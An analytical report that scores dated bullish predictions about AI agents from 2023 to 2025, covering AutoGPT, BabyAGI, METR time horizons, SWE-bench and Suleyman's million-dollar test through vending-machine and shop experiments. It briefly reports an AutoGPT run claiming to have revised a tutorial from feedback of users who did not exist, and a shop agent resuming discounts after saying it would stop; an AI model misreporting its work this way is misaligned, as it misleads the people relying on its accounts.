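# Bullish predictions about AI agents, 2023–2025, scored by the same rules as skeptical ones

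## Which claims are scored, and by what rules

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, works towards a goal over many steps, choosing actions and using their results to decide what to do next. A language model alone only produces text, so developers add a scaffold, which is ordinary software that gives the model tools such as a web browser or a command line, runs the commands it writes, returns the output and prompts it for the next command. An agent fixing a bug might read the error report, open four files, change a line, run the tests, find that two now fail, and try something else.

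Small errors add up over a long chain of steps. An agent that gets each step right 98% of the time, and never recovers from a mistake, finishes a fifty-step task only about 36% of the time (0.98 to the fiftieth power). Real agents do recover from some mistakes, so this estimate is too low, but the weakness was plain in early 2025. According to *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, agents seemed to struggle more with stringing actions together than with the skills needed for single steps. A model could pass a hard exam and still fail at an afternoon of clerical work, and people who watched the same systems made opposite predictions.

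In this report, a bullish claim is a public, dated statement that agents can do something, or will by a certain time. A skeptical claim is a public, dated statement that they cannot, or will not by then. A list of failed skeptical claims shows very little by itself, however damning it looks. Eight failures in eighty predictions is a much better record than eight in ten. Even eight in ten would be no reason to trust bullish speakers if they had failed nine times out of ten on the same kind of question.

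*2025 in AI predictions*, an annual tally of dated forecasts about AI in general, scores twelve forecasts about the year 2025. Nine overestimated what AI would do, one underestimated it, and one was partly right. The only one marked simply "correct" came from a skeptic, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus. Twelve forecasts is a small sample, and the tally has an acknowledged bias, because people who make striking predictions about the near term tend to expect striking things. Still, the results make the skeptics' failures look less unusual.

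### Choosing the claims

A bullish claim qualifies for scoring if a named person or organisation made it between 2023 and 2025, it concerns models that act over many steps, and journalists, investors or researchers repeated it widely. Claims qualify whether or not they came true.

Seven cases qualify. In 2023, enthusiasts saw the programs AutoGPT and BabyAGI as a first step to general intelligence, and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, forecast an agent that could earn a million dollars. In 2024, a start-up announced Devin as the first AI software engineer. The four later cases are the slogan that 2025 would be the year of agents; the forecast by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI would write 90% of code within six months; repeated claims that agents would replace programmers and customer service staff; and *AI 2027*, a scenario that extended a measured trend. Amodei's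 forecast is the weakest fit for the rule, since a model can write code without acting as an agent. The report includes it because it is hard to imagine AI writing nearly all of a company's code without a program that also runs and corrects the code.

The claims were chosen for their prominence, not at random. Bold statements get more attention than careful ones, so the famous claims of either camp are probably worse than that camp's average claim. A 2024 forecast that agents would improve steadily but disappoint a little may have been right, but it made no headlines. The failure rate among seven famous claims is therefore not an estimate of how often optimists err. The cut-off date also distorts the results. All verdicts are as of 6 December 2026, so claims with short deadlines have had time to fail, while claims about 2030 have not.

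### From a sentence to a verdict

The scorer uses the speaker's own words, not the headline version, to set a deadline and a test of success before looking at what happened. A precise test allows a clearer score. Elon Musk said in 2024 that AI would probably be smarter than any single human the next year, and *2025 in AI predictions* could only rate this "mostly false", because models are far better than people at some things and far worse at others. The programmer Victor Taelin offered to bet up to $100,000 on artificial general intelligence by the end of 2025. He defined it as an algorithm that proves theorems in a proof assistant as competently as he does, and by that test his forecast was false.

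Each claim then gets a deadline verdict (was it true on its deadline?), a verdict to date (has the predicted event happened by 6 December 2026, regardless of the deadline?) and a delay ratio. The ratio is the time from the claim to the event, divided by the time the speaker allowed. A ratio of 1 means the event happened on time, and 2 means it took twice as long as the speaker allowed.

Both verdicts are needed because the deadline verdict alone doesn't distinguish a near miss from a forecast that remains unfulfilled years later. One forecaster in the same tally expected a model on the level of OpenAI's o3 that fit into 256 gigabytes of memory by the third quarter of 2025. The Chinese lab DeepSeek released one with similar scores in the fourth quarter. The deadline verdict is false, but the ratio is only a little above 1.

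A pair of invented claims illustrates the procedure. On 1 March 2024, the head of a start-up says that within a year an agent will book a business trip from start to finish. The same day, a critic replies that no agent will do so by then. Both claims have a deadline of 1 March 2025. The narrow reading of the first claim requires one documented trip in which an agent arranges flights, hotel and expenses with no human help after the request. If this happens on 1 September 2025, eighteen months after the prediction, the delay ratio is 18/12, or 1.5.

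So the start-up head was wrong at the deadline and the critic was right. The verdict to date and the ratio are the same for both, since they spoke of the same event, but a bullish prediction is correct if the ratio is 1 or less, and a skeptical one if it is above 1. Suppose a bolder critic had said on the same day that no agent would manage it within five years. An agent managed it after eighteen months, so that critic's ratio is 18/60, or 0.3. Both the start-up head and the bolder critic were wrong, the first by a factor of 1.5 and the second by a factor of more than three. This report later tests the skeptics' own claims by turning them into their opposites in the same way.

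| Claim on 1 March 2024 | Time allowed | Deadline verdict | Has it happened by 6 December 2026? | Delay ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent will book a trip within a year | 12 months | False | Yes | 1.5 |
| No agent will within a year | 12 months | True | Yes | 1.5 |
| No agent will within five years | 60 months | False | Yes | 0.3 |
| No agent ever will | No limit | None; false once an agent did | Yes | None |
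| Broad reading: agents will book most business trips within a year | 12 months | False | No | Above 2.7 |

In the last row, the start-up head may have meant, and listeners surely heard, that agents would take over the booking of trips in general. When a claim has both a narrow and a broad reading, each gets a score. The broad event has not happened in the 33 months since the claim, so its ratio is at least 33/12, or 2.75. The ratio will be 3.25 if agents start booking most business trips in June 2027, and there will be no ratio if they never do. Averaging this lower bound with ratios for events that did happen would make bullish predictions look more accurate than they were, because it treats every pending event as if it happened today.

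The calculation also fails for claims that agents will "never" do something, because there is no allowed time to divide by. A single success refutes such a claim, but no amount of waiting confirms it. The bullish equivalent is "eventually", which also sets no deadline, so a success can confirm the claim but a delay can't refute it.

The deadline for a claim in the present tense ("this agent can already do the job of an engineer") is the day of the statement. Calculating the ratio would mean dividing by zero, so we count the months until the claim became true instead. When a speaker gives a range, we use the end that favors the speaker. "Three to six months" counts as six for a bullish claim, and "not for five to ten years" counts as five for a skeptical one. We don't treat a median as a deadline, because a forecaster who names 2028 as a median year has put half of the probability later than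 that.

### Probabilities and hedges

Deadlines test a prediction's timing, but not whether the speaker was as sure as the evidence allowed. That depends on calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often things happen. Events to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives 70% occur about 70% of the time. Probabilities are usually scored with the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), averaged over forecasts. Lower is better. In 2024, Aidan McLau gave a probability of 0.6 that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, in 2025, but none did.

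- Forecast 0.6, event did not happen: (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36
- Forecast 0.6, event happened: (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16

Anyone who answers 0.5 to every question gets a Brier score of 0.25, and McLau did worse than that on this question. One miss is almost no evidence about McLau's calibration, because events with a probability of 0.6 fail to happen four times in ten. It would take dozens of such forecasts to see whether the failures came too often. A perfectly calibrated forecaster can also have a mediocre Brier score. Someone who says 0.6 ten times and is right six times scores 0.24, because forecasts so close to 0.5 carry little information.

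Most of the famous claims about agents came with no probability. People say "will" when they mean "I expect so", so reading it as 100% would overstate their confidence and give a single miss the worst possible score, 1. A scorer who assumes 80% instead is grading a number the speaker never gave. These claims can still show whether a camp was early or late, and by how much, but measuring calibration requires stated probabilities, such as those collected in surveys of many people.

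Some predictions are hedged so heavily that they can't turn out false. Musk said of digital superintelligence in 2025 that "it may happen this year", and Marcus "wouldn't be shocked" if no system reliably solved any of the hard tasks on a list by the end of 2025. Both also made firmer claims, and this report scores those instead. Musk predicted superintelligence "next year for sure", and Marcus predicted that at most four of the tasks would be solved. When a speaker says only that something "may" or "could" happen, the report still gives its verdicts on the event, but the speaker earns neither credit nor blame. "Probably" and "likely" count as claims because they put the chance above one half.

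### SWE-bench and the time horizon

Claims from both camps repeatedly cite SWE-bench, which tests agents on real problems from public software projects. The model receives a project's code and a description of a problem, then writes a change to the code. The problem counts as solved if the project's own automatic tests then pass, and the score is the percentage of problems solved. Claims also cite SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 problems that people checked for fairness. From August 2024, it was the standard figure in announcements of new models.

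The best published scores on SWE-bench Verified were about 80% at the end of 2025. OpenAI, which had published the subset, stopped using it in *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) because some tests were faulty and problems had leaked into training data, so a model may reproduce a solution it could not have found itself. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. As of late 2026, SWE-bench Verified is no longer a useful measure of the best models, and a difference of a few points between them means nothing. Passing the tests also never fully showed that a model could do the job. According to a summary of METR's research, *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), human maintainers rejected half of the passing changes over code quality and broken conventions.

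METR's own measure, the time horizon, is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes with a given success rate. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR pays professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. Agents then attempt each task six times. A logistic curve links the chance of success to the human time. If h is the 50% horizon and t the length of a task, the curve has the form

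p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where b sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. At t = h the chance is one half. For an 80% chance the task must be shorter, by a factor of 4^(1/b); with b = 1, a model with a four-hour horizon at 50% has a one-hour horizon at 80%. The horizon is a measure of difficulty. It is not the time that an agent can run unattended, and agents usually finish much faster than the human would. Nor does it guarantee even odds on every task of that length. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, and of the tasks around that length it always solved a third, never solved a third and sometimes solved the rest.

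In January 2026 the longest measured horizon was about five hours, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, recorded about 12 hours for its successor, Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because METR was running out of tasks that the best models failed, and METR later called any reading above 16 hours unreliable. On 20 November it published an update with much longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, put the horizon of recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about one human work week, doubling every 3.6 months. Most of the human completion times for the new tasks are estimates.

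The one-week time horizon is a rough estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked METR's earlier data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If something similar holds for the new tasks, a horizon reported as 40 hours could be anywhere from 17 to 92. Equal multiples of the horizon also don't represent equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that two-minute and thirty-minute tasks are nearly equally hard for AI, so going from 3 to 30 minutes is a much smaller advance than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Claims about the pace of the trend are therefore easier to score than claims that a model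 will reach an exact horizon.

Cotra's forecast can test calibration because it gives percentiles. In January she put the longest time horizon at the end of 2026 at a median of 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 and an 80th of about 40. A work week is at her 80th percentile, which is high but not outlandish, though the comparison is loose because the tasks changed.

How far any of this carries over to ordinary work is disputed, which matters for claims read broadly. METR's original tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring, and its human testers lack a regular employee's background knowledge. The November update also included tasks that call for judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that in one of them, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the results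 useful. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that at 80% success the horizon on real research work is measured in minutes, and that estimates built on METR's chart are 33 and 41 times too long. Those estimates were converted from another index, not measured by METR on the same models, so the exact multiples deserve little trust, but the direction of the gap is harder to dismiss. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

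## AutoGPT and BabyAGI as a first step to general intelligence (2023)

AutoGPT and BabyAGI were the first language-model agents to become famous. Toran Bruce Richards, a game developer in Edinburgh, published the code of AutoGPT on 30 March 2023, and Yohei Nakajima, a venture capitalist in Seattle, published BabyAGI on 2 April. Both programs were scaffolds that repeatedly called GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, until the work was done or the user stopped them. According to Sequoia Capital's *Agents on the Brain*, by 21 April AutoGPT had over 100,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub, more than the programming language Go.

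Some of the excitement was about market research and email, but much of it was about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term with no agreed definition that usually means AI that can do nearly any intellectual work a person can.

### The two loops

Xiao (2023), in *Auto-GPT Unmasked*, printed one step of an AutoGPT run whose goal was a website for to-do lists. With that example filled in, the loop goes like this:

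1. The user names the agent and types in a role and a few goals.
2. The program assembles a prompt from the goals, a list of permitted commands (search the web, write a file, run code, start another agent) and as much recent history as fits.
3. GPT-4 replies in a fixed format, with thoughts, reasoning, a plan made of subtasks, a criticism of the plan, and one command. Here the plan was to check for a new version of VueJS, a toolkit for building web pages, update it if necessary, and then start on the site. The command was a Google search for the latest version.
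4. The user approves the command, rejects it or types a comment. Users in a hurry can approve the next hundred commands at once.
5. The program runs the command and writes the result to memory.
6. It builds the next prompt from the goals, the latest steps and any stored passages close in meaning to the current situation, then goes back to step 3.

The memory was necessary because GPT-4 retained nothing between calls, and the standard version could take in only about 8,000 tokens (word fragments) at a time. On a long run, the early steps no longer fit into the prompt, and the agent could recover them only if a memory search happened to find them. Chen, who read AutoGPT's code on behalf of the investment firm Sequoia, reported in *Exploring Autonomous Agents* that it could also make a second call, in which the model reviewed its own proposed action. The rest of AutoGPT was little more than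 prompts, a loop and some storage.

BabyAGI kept its plan in a separate queue of tasks. The user supplied an objective and a first task. In each round, the program took the first task in the queue and made three calls to the model: one to do the task, one to write new tasks based on the result, and one to reorder the queue. Nakajima modeled this on his own working day, in which he starts with the first item on a list, adds to the list as he goes and reorders it at night. The published version had 105 lines of code, according to Fast Company Middle East's *Auto-GPT and BabyAGI*. Kahn (2023) reported in *BabyAGI is taking Silicon Valley by storm. Should we be scared?* that the original only wrote text, and that other developers added versions that could act on the internet.

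### The claims of spring 2023

People made two different claims about AutoGPT and BabyAGI, often in the same paragraph. One was that the programs were already an early form of general intelligence. The other was that they worked poorly but would improve fast.

The first claim was mostly second-hand. Schlicht (2023) wrote in April, in *The Complete Beginners Guide To Autonomous Agents*, that "many think" these agents are "the beginning of true Artificial General Intelligence". Schlicht ran a company that was building agents for brands, and had shown a draft to 125 acquaintances. One of them called a language model in a loop "primitive AGI", on the grounds that the loop was enough to make it plan and remember. The same month, Fast Company's reporter wrote that agents suggest "an important step toward artificial general intelligence", but conceded that BabyAGI was not generally intelligent.

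Forum writers made the second claim more boldly. Seth Herd, who writes about AI alignment, argued in *Agentized LLMs will change the alignment landscape*, online by 12 April, that such programs "may fan the sparks of AGI in GPT-4 into a fire". He thought breaking a problem into parts and checking progress were central to human intelligence, and the loop supplied both, along with a memory for past events. He admitted that the existing programs were limited and error-prone. But they had taken only days to write, which suggested to him that improving them would be easy too. He expected "an internet full of LLM-bots 'thinking' up and doing stuff within a year".

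Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, was harder to place in either camp. In *On AutoGPT*, from mid-April, he expected the programs to stay "severely limited" in the short term and thought it would be fair to call them "overhyped". He guessed that economically important effects would come roughly when agents had access to a model like GPT-4.5, or "in something like a year" if that took long. A reader in the comments gave the most direct statement of the short route to AGI, writing that once AutoGPT's creators learned to prune its useless actions, and if costs fell, "then we'll probably have a full-on AGI on our hands".

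*The Anatomy of Autonomy*, an article in the newsletter Latent Space, made a commercial claim: "The fifth killer app is here, and it is Autonomous Agents." It put each such application at more than $100 million. But it also compared agents in 2023 to self-driving cars in about 2015, and predicted that people would hand over control gradually during the next decade. Sequoia Capital said that agents might offer a glimmer of AGI or might be one more moment among many, a statement that no outcome could contradict.

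Cautions appeared in the same weeks, sometimes in the same articles. Nakajima published his code with a note that he didn't mean to imply it was AGI; a friend had come up with the name BabyAGI half in jest. Kahn wrote in Fortune that BabyAGI was "definitely not AGI". In VentureBeat, the Nvidia scientist Jim Fan called AutoGPT "a fun experiment" and warned that most of the impressive demonstrations were heavily cherry-picked. In Chatterjee's *You Shouldn't Get on the AutoGPT Hype Train Yet. Here's Why*, Aleksa Gordic, formerly of DeepMind, complained about people who had very little idea how AutoGPT worked and implied that it was generally intelligent. Anyone following the subject in April 2023 could therefore have read an accurate description of the programs' limits.

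### What users got

Avram Piltch of Tom's Hardware tested both programs and found no practical use that either did well. His best AutoGPT session took 45 minutes and dozens of steps to produce a three-page website for an invented design company. The site's privacy policy listed user data that the company collected, although he had specified that it collected none. In another session, the agent said it would test a Windows tutorial on a sample group of users. It had no users to test it on, but about ten seconds later it reported that it had revised the text in response to their feedback.

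When Piltch asked BabyAGI for five tutorials, it wrote the first, then replaced its whole task list and started again at number one, sometimes on a topic it had covered two steps earlier. The developer Sully Omar, quoted by Fast Company, asked an agent to research the market for waterproof shoes and found it researching shoelaces. Chatterjee quotes one user who said AutoGPT had completed none of the tasks they gave it, and another who had paid for it to run in a loop.

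Xiao calculated that a step that filled GPT-4's input limit cost 28.8 cents, so a small task of about 50 such steps cost $14.40. The program could not save a successful run as a reusable procedure, so a user who had paid for a Christmas recipe would pay the full amount again for a Thanksgiving one. Some users reported loops that lasted all night.

Mowshowitz said AutoGPT had so far achieved "absolutely nothing," then partly took this back because a few people had found it faster than ordinary GPT-4 for market research. But most of the positive reports were about tasks GPT-4 could do without the loop.

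### Why long chains failed

If an agent succeeds at each step with probability p and can't recover from mistakes, it completes n steps with probability pⁿ. At p = 0.95, that is about 36% for 20 steps and 8% for Xiao's 50. To finish 50 steps half the time, an agent needs p = 0.986, or about one mistake every 70 steps. Daniel Jeffries, formerly of Stability AI, told VentureBeat that AutoGPT's reasoning failed 15 to 30% of the time. If he meant per step, which he didn't specify, the chance of completing ten steps was between 3 and 20%.

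Skeptics later built a general case against agents on this sum. To allow for recovery, suppose that a check detects a failed step with probability c, and that a second attempt then succeeds with probability r. Each step now comes out right with probability

q = p + (1 − p) × c × r

and the whole task with probability qⁿ. The table uses p = 0.95 and assumes that a second attempt is as reliable as the first, so r is also 0.95.

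| Share of errors the check detects (c) | Success per step (q) | 20 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.950 | 36% | 8% |
| 50% | 0.974 | 59% | 26% |
| 90% | 0.993 | 86% | 70% |
| 100% | 0.998 | 95% | 88% |

A good check changes the outcome far more than a slightly better model would, and it can pay for itself. At Xiao's prices, and if failed runs also go to the end, an agent without checks spends about $187 for each 50-step task it completes. Suppose a check costs as much as a step and detects 90% of errors. The price of a run doubles to about $29, but the price of a completed task falls to about $42. (A check that also rejects good work would save less.)

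AutoGPT did check itself, criticising its own plan at every step. In a survey of agent designs that June, Weng (2023) described this kind of self-reflection as vital to letting agents refine their earlier decisions. But in 2023 both c and r were low. In Piltch's tutorial, the model reviewed its own work with no new information, so c was close to zero. Worse, the imaginary feedback went into the history from which the program built its next prompt. Chen describes the opposite case, in which an agent tries to open a tweet and gets an error message because nobody has logged in. The message makes the failure obvious, so c is practically 1, but the agent doesn't know that logging in would help, so r is close to zero. It gets stuck in a loop, trying the same thing again.

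Mowshowitz had written that getting caught in a loop was "easy enough to fix". Detecting a repeated action is easy, but it raises only c. The agent still needs a better approach to try next, and in 2023 the scaffold couldn't supply one.

### The same loop with different models

Agents still used this design in 2025. a16z's *What Is an AI Agent?*, from April 2025, cites Anthropic's definition of an agent as a language model that runs in a loop and uses tools, which also describes AutoGPT. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, both released in 2025, read files, make a change, run the tests, read the errors and try again. They also keep a list of subtasks, as BabyAGI did.

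The main change was in the model. Herd came back to his post around the start of 2025 and found that progress had been "a bit slower" than he expected. He gave two main reasons. First, people seldom write out their reasoning in full, so ordinary training text contains too little of it for models to learn to reason well step by step. Developers had to train them specially for it, as OpenAI did with o1. Second, agents couldn't read many web pages until models could see the screen, because the pages' code alone wasn't enough.

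Developers also began to train models to use tools. They first applied reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, to mathematics, logic and code. By April 2025, in a comment that Willison (2025) posted, the engineer Andriy Burkov noted that the method had spread to factual questions that require several searches, and thought this was probably how developers had trained the "deep search" models. A model trained this way gets practice at responding to failed searches, represented by r in the formula above. Programming also helps with c, because a test suite reports errors even when the model has not detected them.

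Chen had come close to this in 2023. He suggested training models on records of agents' runs, and concluded that working agents would also have to wait for better models. Herd had inferred from a few days' coding that reliability would come easily too. It didn't, because a demonstration needs only one lucky chain of steps, while a product needs q above 0.98 on tasks that nobody has picked in advance. If a task at the one-week time horizon of late 2026 takes 1,000 steps, an agent that completes it half the time lets an error through only about once in 1,400 steps.

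### Scoring the product and the design

The product claim is that AutoGPT and similar agents could already do demanding work by themselves. Jay Scambler, a consultant quoted by VentureBeat, made it most plainly, writing that a team of agents "can find answers to almost any problem". This was false when he wrote it. The claim came true about two years later, with the coding agents of 2025, if read narrowly as requiring only an agent that can build a small website as instructed. On a broad reading, it is still false after 44 months, since none of the six models Epoch AI tested on its own work met the standard it sets for its staff.

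The design claim was that capable agents would take the form of a language model in a loop with tools and memory. It had no deadline, so it gets no delay ratio, but it has come true despite respectable opposition. In *Autonomous LLM Agents Are At Least 10 Years Out*, Rickard calculated in 2023 that one agent working office hours would cost $3 million a year. He assumed one call per second, but Xiao put a GPT-4 call at about ten seconds, so the true figure was nearer $300,000, and prices have fallen considerably since. Rickard's ten years run until 2033. The enthusiasts deserve credit for the design, but less for the idea that the loop itself would bring most of the improvement.

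| Claim, April 2023 | Time allowed | Deadline verdict | Has it happened by 6 December 2026? | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scambler: agents can answer almost any problem | None (present tense) | False | No | Over 44 months |
| Latent Space: agents are a killer app now | None (present tense) | False | Yes | About two years |
| Herd: an internet full of bots | 12 months | False | Yes, on a loose reading | Ratio between 2 and 3.7 |
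| Mowshowitz: important economic effects | About 12 months | False | Yes | Ratio about 2 |
| Schlicht: wide adoption | Under 7 years | Not due until 2030 | Yes, among programmers | Ratio about 0.5 or less |

The Latent Space verdict is based on revenue, which passed $100 million for coding agents in 2025. Herd's ratio is a range because there is no set number of bots at which the internet counts as full. Mowshowitz's forecast was better than his row suggests. He tied it to a model first and a date second, and OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025, the year coding agents became a serious business. He was also right that AutoGPT would disappoint in the short term. Schlicht's claim counts as having come true early only because its seven-year limit is generous. He had also promised that it would happen "blazingly fast", which can't be turned into a number.

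The claims about general intelligence are too vague to score. There is no test for a "step toward" AGI, because any part that appears in a later system would count as one. Herd's claim is hedged with "may", so it gets neither credit nor blame. Schlicht explained AGI as AI that has gained sentience and become "alive", so scoring his claim would first require settling whether a program is conscious. "AutoGPT is the next BIG thing in AI", one of several posts from 11 and 12 April collected by the blogger Christian, is true or false depending on what counts as AutoGPT. The comment under Mowshowitz's post is the closest to a real forecast because it names its conditions. Costs have come down and agents waste far fewer steps, but people looking at the same models still disagree on whether the result is AGI.

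## Mustafa Suleyman's forecast of an agent that earns a million dollars (2023)

Mustafa Suleyman, who ran the start-up Inflection AI in 2023, saw AutoGPT as one ingredient of a much more capable kind of agent. That July, ahead of his book *The Coming Wave*, he proposed a test for such agents in MIT Technology Review. A machine passes the original Turing test if judges can't tell its written conversation from a person's. In *My new Turing test would see if AI can make $1 million*, Suleyman (2023) argued that chatbots had almost passed that test already, and that passing it shows little about what an AI can get done.

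To pass Suleyman's version of the Turing test, an AI has to carry out the instruction "Go make $1 million on a retail web platform in a few months", starting with $100,000. It would research and design products, deal with manufacturers, negotiate contracts and run the marketing. A person could give approval at various points, open the bank account and sign documents, "but the work would all be done by an AI". Suleyman wrote that something like this "could be as little as two years away".

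### A precise test with a vague date

Suleyman's forecast is easier to score than any other bullish claim of 2023, because the test is whether an account holds $1 million. It also specifies the starting money, the kind of business and what help people may give. By contrast, people can argue for years over whether AutoGPT was a step toward general intelligence.

It is still unclear whether "make $1 million" refers to sales, profit or a final balance. Fortune (2023) described the task as turning $100,000 into $1 million, while The Decoder's *Deepmind founder proposes a new kind of Turing test* described it as earning a profit of $1 million. For a retailer with a 10% profit margin, $1 million in sales would yield only $100,000 in profit, and turning $100,000 into $1 million would require $9 million in sales.

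Luck is a bigger problem. An agent that starts with $100,000 and makes fair bets until it has either $1 million or nothing has a one in ten chance of reaching $1 million, because fair bets leave its average balance unchanged. If fifteen agents did this, the chance that at least one would pass is 79%. Filling a warehouse with a single fashionable toy is a similar gamble. One success therefore means little unless we know how many agents tried. Five successes in ten attempts would be convincing, since ten agents making fair bets would do that well only about once in 600 trials.

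Hackaday objected that most people would fail the test too, and that a simple script for choosing mutual funds would pass given enough time. The time limit rules out the script, because money growing at 7% a year takes 34 years to increase tenfold. The point about people is a good one, because plenty of competent shopkeepers never make $1 million. An agent could run a decent business and still fail.

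The allowance for human approvals is hard to enforce. Someone who approves a hundred of an agent's decisions and rejects the three worst is doing part of a manager's job. If an experienced merchant picks the product, the merchant may be responsible for most of the profit. Suleyman's wording doesn't allow a person to pick the product, but an outsider would need a full record of the run to check. An agent that does its user's shopping doesn't count, because it spends money instead of earning it. One documented success is enough for scoring if people only approved and signed, since the instruction requires only one.

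The date is much less precise than the test. "As little as two years" gives the earliest plausible date but no latest one, and "could" is a hedge. The Decoder reported it as a flat prediction that AI would create and sell products autonomously within two years. At the World Economic Forum in January 2024, he said AI would be able to create and run its own business within five years, according to the news report in *Mustafa Suleyman's AI predictions*. The two statements are compatible if he expected the capability to arrive between mid-2025 and early 2029.

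By January 2026 Suleyman was head of Microsoft AI and still waiting for such an agent. In a post quoted by Telecomlive, he called it "the next big milestone" and asked whether one could "take $100k and legally turn it into $1M". This version of the test requires the agent to act legally but drops the retail platform and the time limit, so Hackaday's script would eventually pass it.

### Vending machines, simulated and real

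In late 2024, Andon Labs, a company that tests how AI runs businesses, built Vending-Bench, a simulation in which a model runs one vending machine for a simulated year. At first no model could plan far ahead, according to *Andon Labs が Pion を公開した理由* (technews, 2026), which summarizes the company's own account. Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to contact the FBI about a supposed hack of its bank account. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, was the first model to beat the human baseline.

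The current version, described in Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, is closer to real trade. The model starts with $500 and pays a $2 daily fee for the machine's location. It searches for suppliers online, orders by email, moves stock into the machine and sets prices. Some suppliers overcharge or try to substitute different goods, deliveries arrive late, and unhappy customers demand refunds. A model that can't pay the fee for more than ten days in a row is eliminated. By September 2026 the best result was GPT-6 Astra's average of $15,515 over five runs.

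That is 31 times the starting money, and Suleyman's test required only ten. But multiples are easy to reach from a small sum. One machine earned about $15,000 in a year, so gaining $900,000 would take sixty machines in a year, or 240 in three months. The simulation also supplies the customers, so the agent never has to persuade anybody to visit. Sales depend on the price, the weather, the season and the day of the week.

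In Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs tried this with real goods. In spring 2025 Anthropic put a small refrigerator, baskets and an iPad for checkout in its San Francisco office, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran the shop for about a month. The agent chose the stock, set the prices and answered customers on the office chat system. Andon Labs' staff restocked the shop and, without telling the agent, also acted as its wholesaler.

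The shop lost money. A customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, and the agent replied that it would keep the request in mind. It sold tungsten cubes for less than it had paid, and for a time told customers to send payments to an account that didn't exist. It gave a 25% discount to Anthropic employees, who were nearly all of its customers. When one of them pointed this out, it said it would stop offering discount codes, but resumed within days.

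Anthropic started a second phase with newer models, Claude Sonnet 4 and then 4.5. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), the agent could now see what it had paid for each item, browse suppliers' websites and collect payment before ordering. The most useful change was requiring it to look up costs and delivery times before quoting a price. A second agent, acting as chief executive, helped less. It cut discounts by about 80%, but it also tripled refunds and approved requests for lenient treatment eight times as often as it refused them.

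Loss-making weeks mostly disappeared, and the business grew to three cities. But staff still had to confirm every purchase, deliver the goods and get the agents out of bad deals. Both agents were ready to sign a contract to buy onions in January at a price set in advance, until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans trade in onion futures. Wall Street Journal reporters who tested the system talked it into giving away its whole inventory, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

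Andon Labs says that by the end of 2025, about two and a half years after Suleyman's article, the best models could run a vending machine at a profit. The profit was far below $1 million, and the machine's customers worked in the same building.

### Agents that run whole businesses

In 2026 Andon Labs gave an agent called Luna $100,000, the sum Suleyman had named. Its founders put the money in a bank account, signed a three-year lease on a San Francisco shop at $7,500 a month, and told Luna to make a profit, as The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026) reports. The shop, Andon Market, opened on 10 April. Luna forecast a profit within three months, but the founders told KTVU that this was unlikely (*New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*).

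Five months later the $100,000 had fallen to $60,000. Rent for that period comes to $37,500, which would explain nearly all of the loss if it was paid from the same account. But a reporter for SFGate, quoted by Slashdot, found that revenue was also far below the cost of running the model. The reporter saw no other customers and little that anyone would need.

It is also doubtful how far Luna runs the shop. Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson told Fortune (2026) that its businesses have zero human "decision-makers", yet the company's staff approve significant purchases, according to Moneywise. *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026) reports that when Luna recommended dismissing an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, people reviewed the decision and carried it out. Suleyman's rules permit all of that, but they fit less well with the account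 of a clerk who told IEEE Spectrum "It's almost like I'm running the store" and sometimes ignored Luna's instructions to avoid leaving the sales floor.

A café that Andon Labs opened in Stockholm took in more than $4,000 in its first two weeks, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*. The agent running the café charged a start-up $317 to name a pastry after the company for three months. In September the café and the shop were both still losing money.

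Online businesses are closer to Suleyman's test than shops are, since they need no rent or counter staff. In Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business*, an agent with a $350 budget took over a working iPhone app that had 61 users. The agent improved the code, then spent most of its 24 hours looking for a way to reach customers. The app gained five users and earned no revenue.

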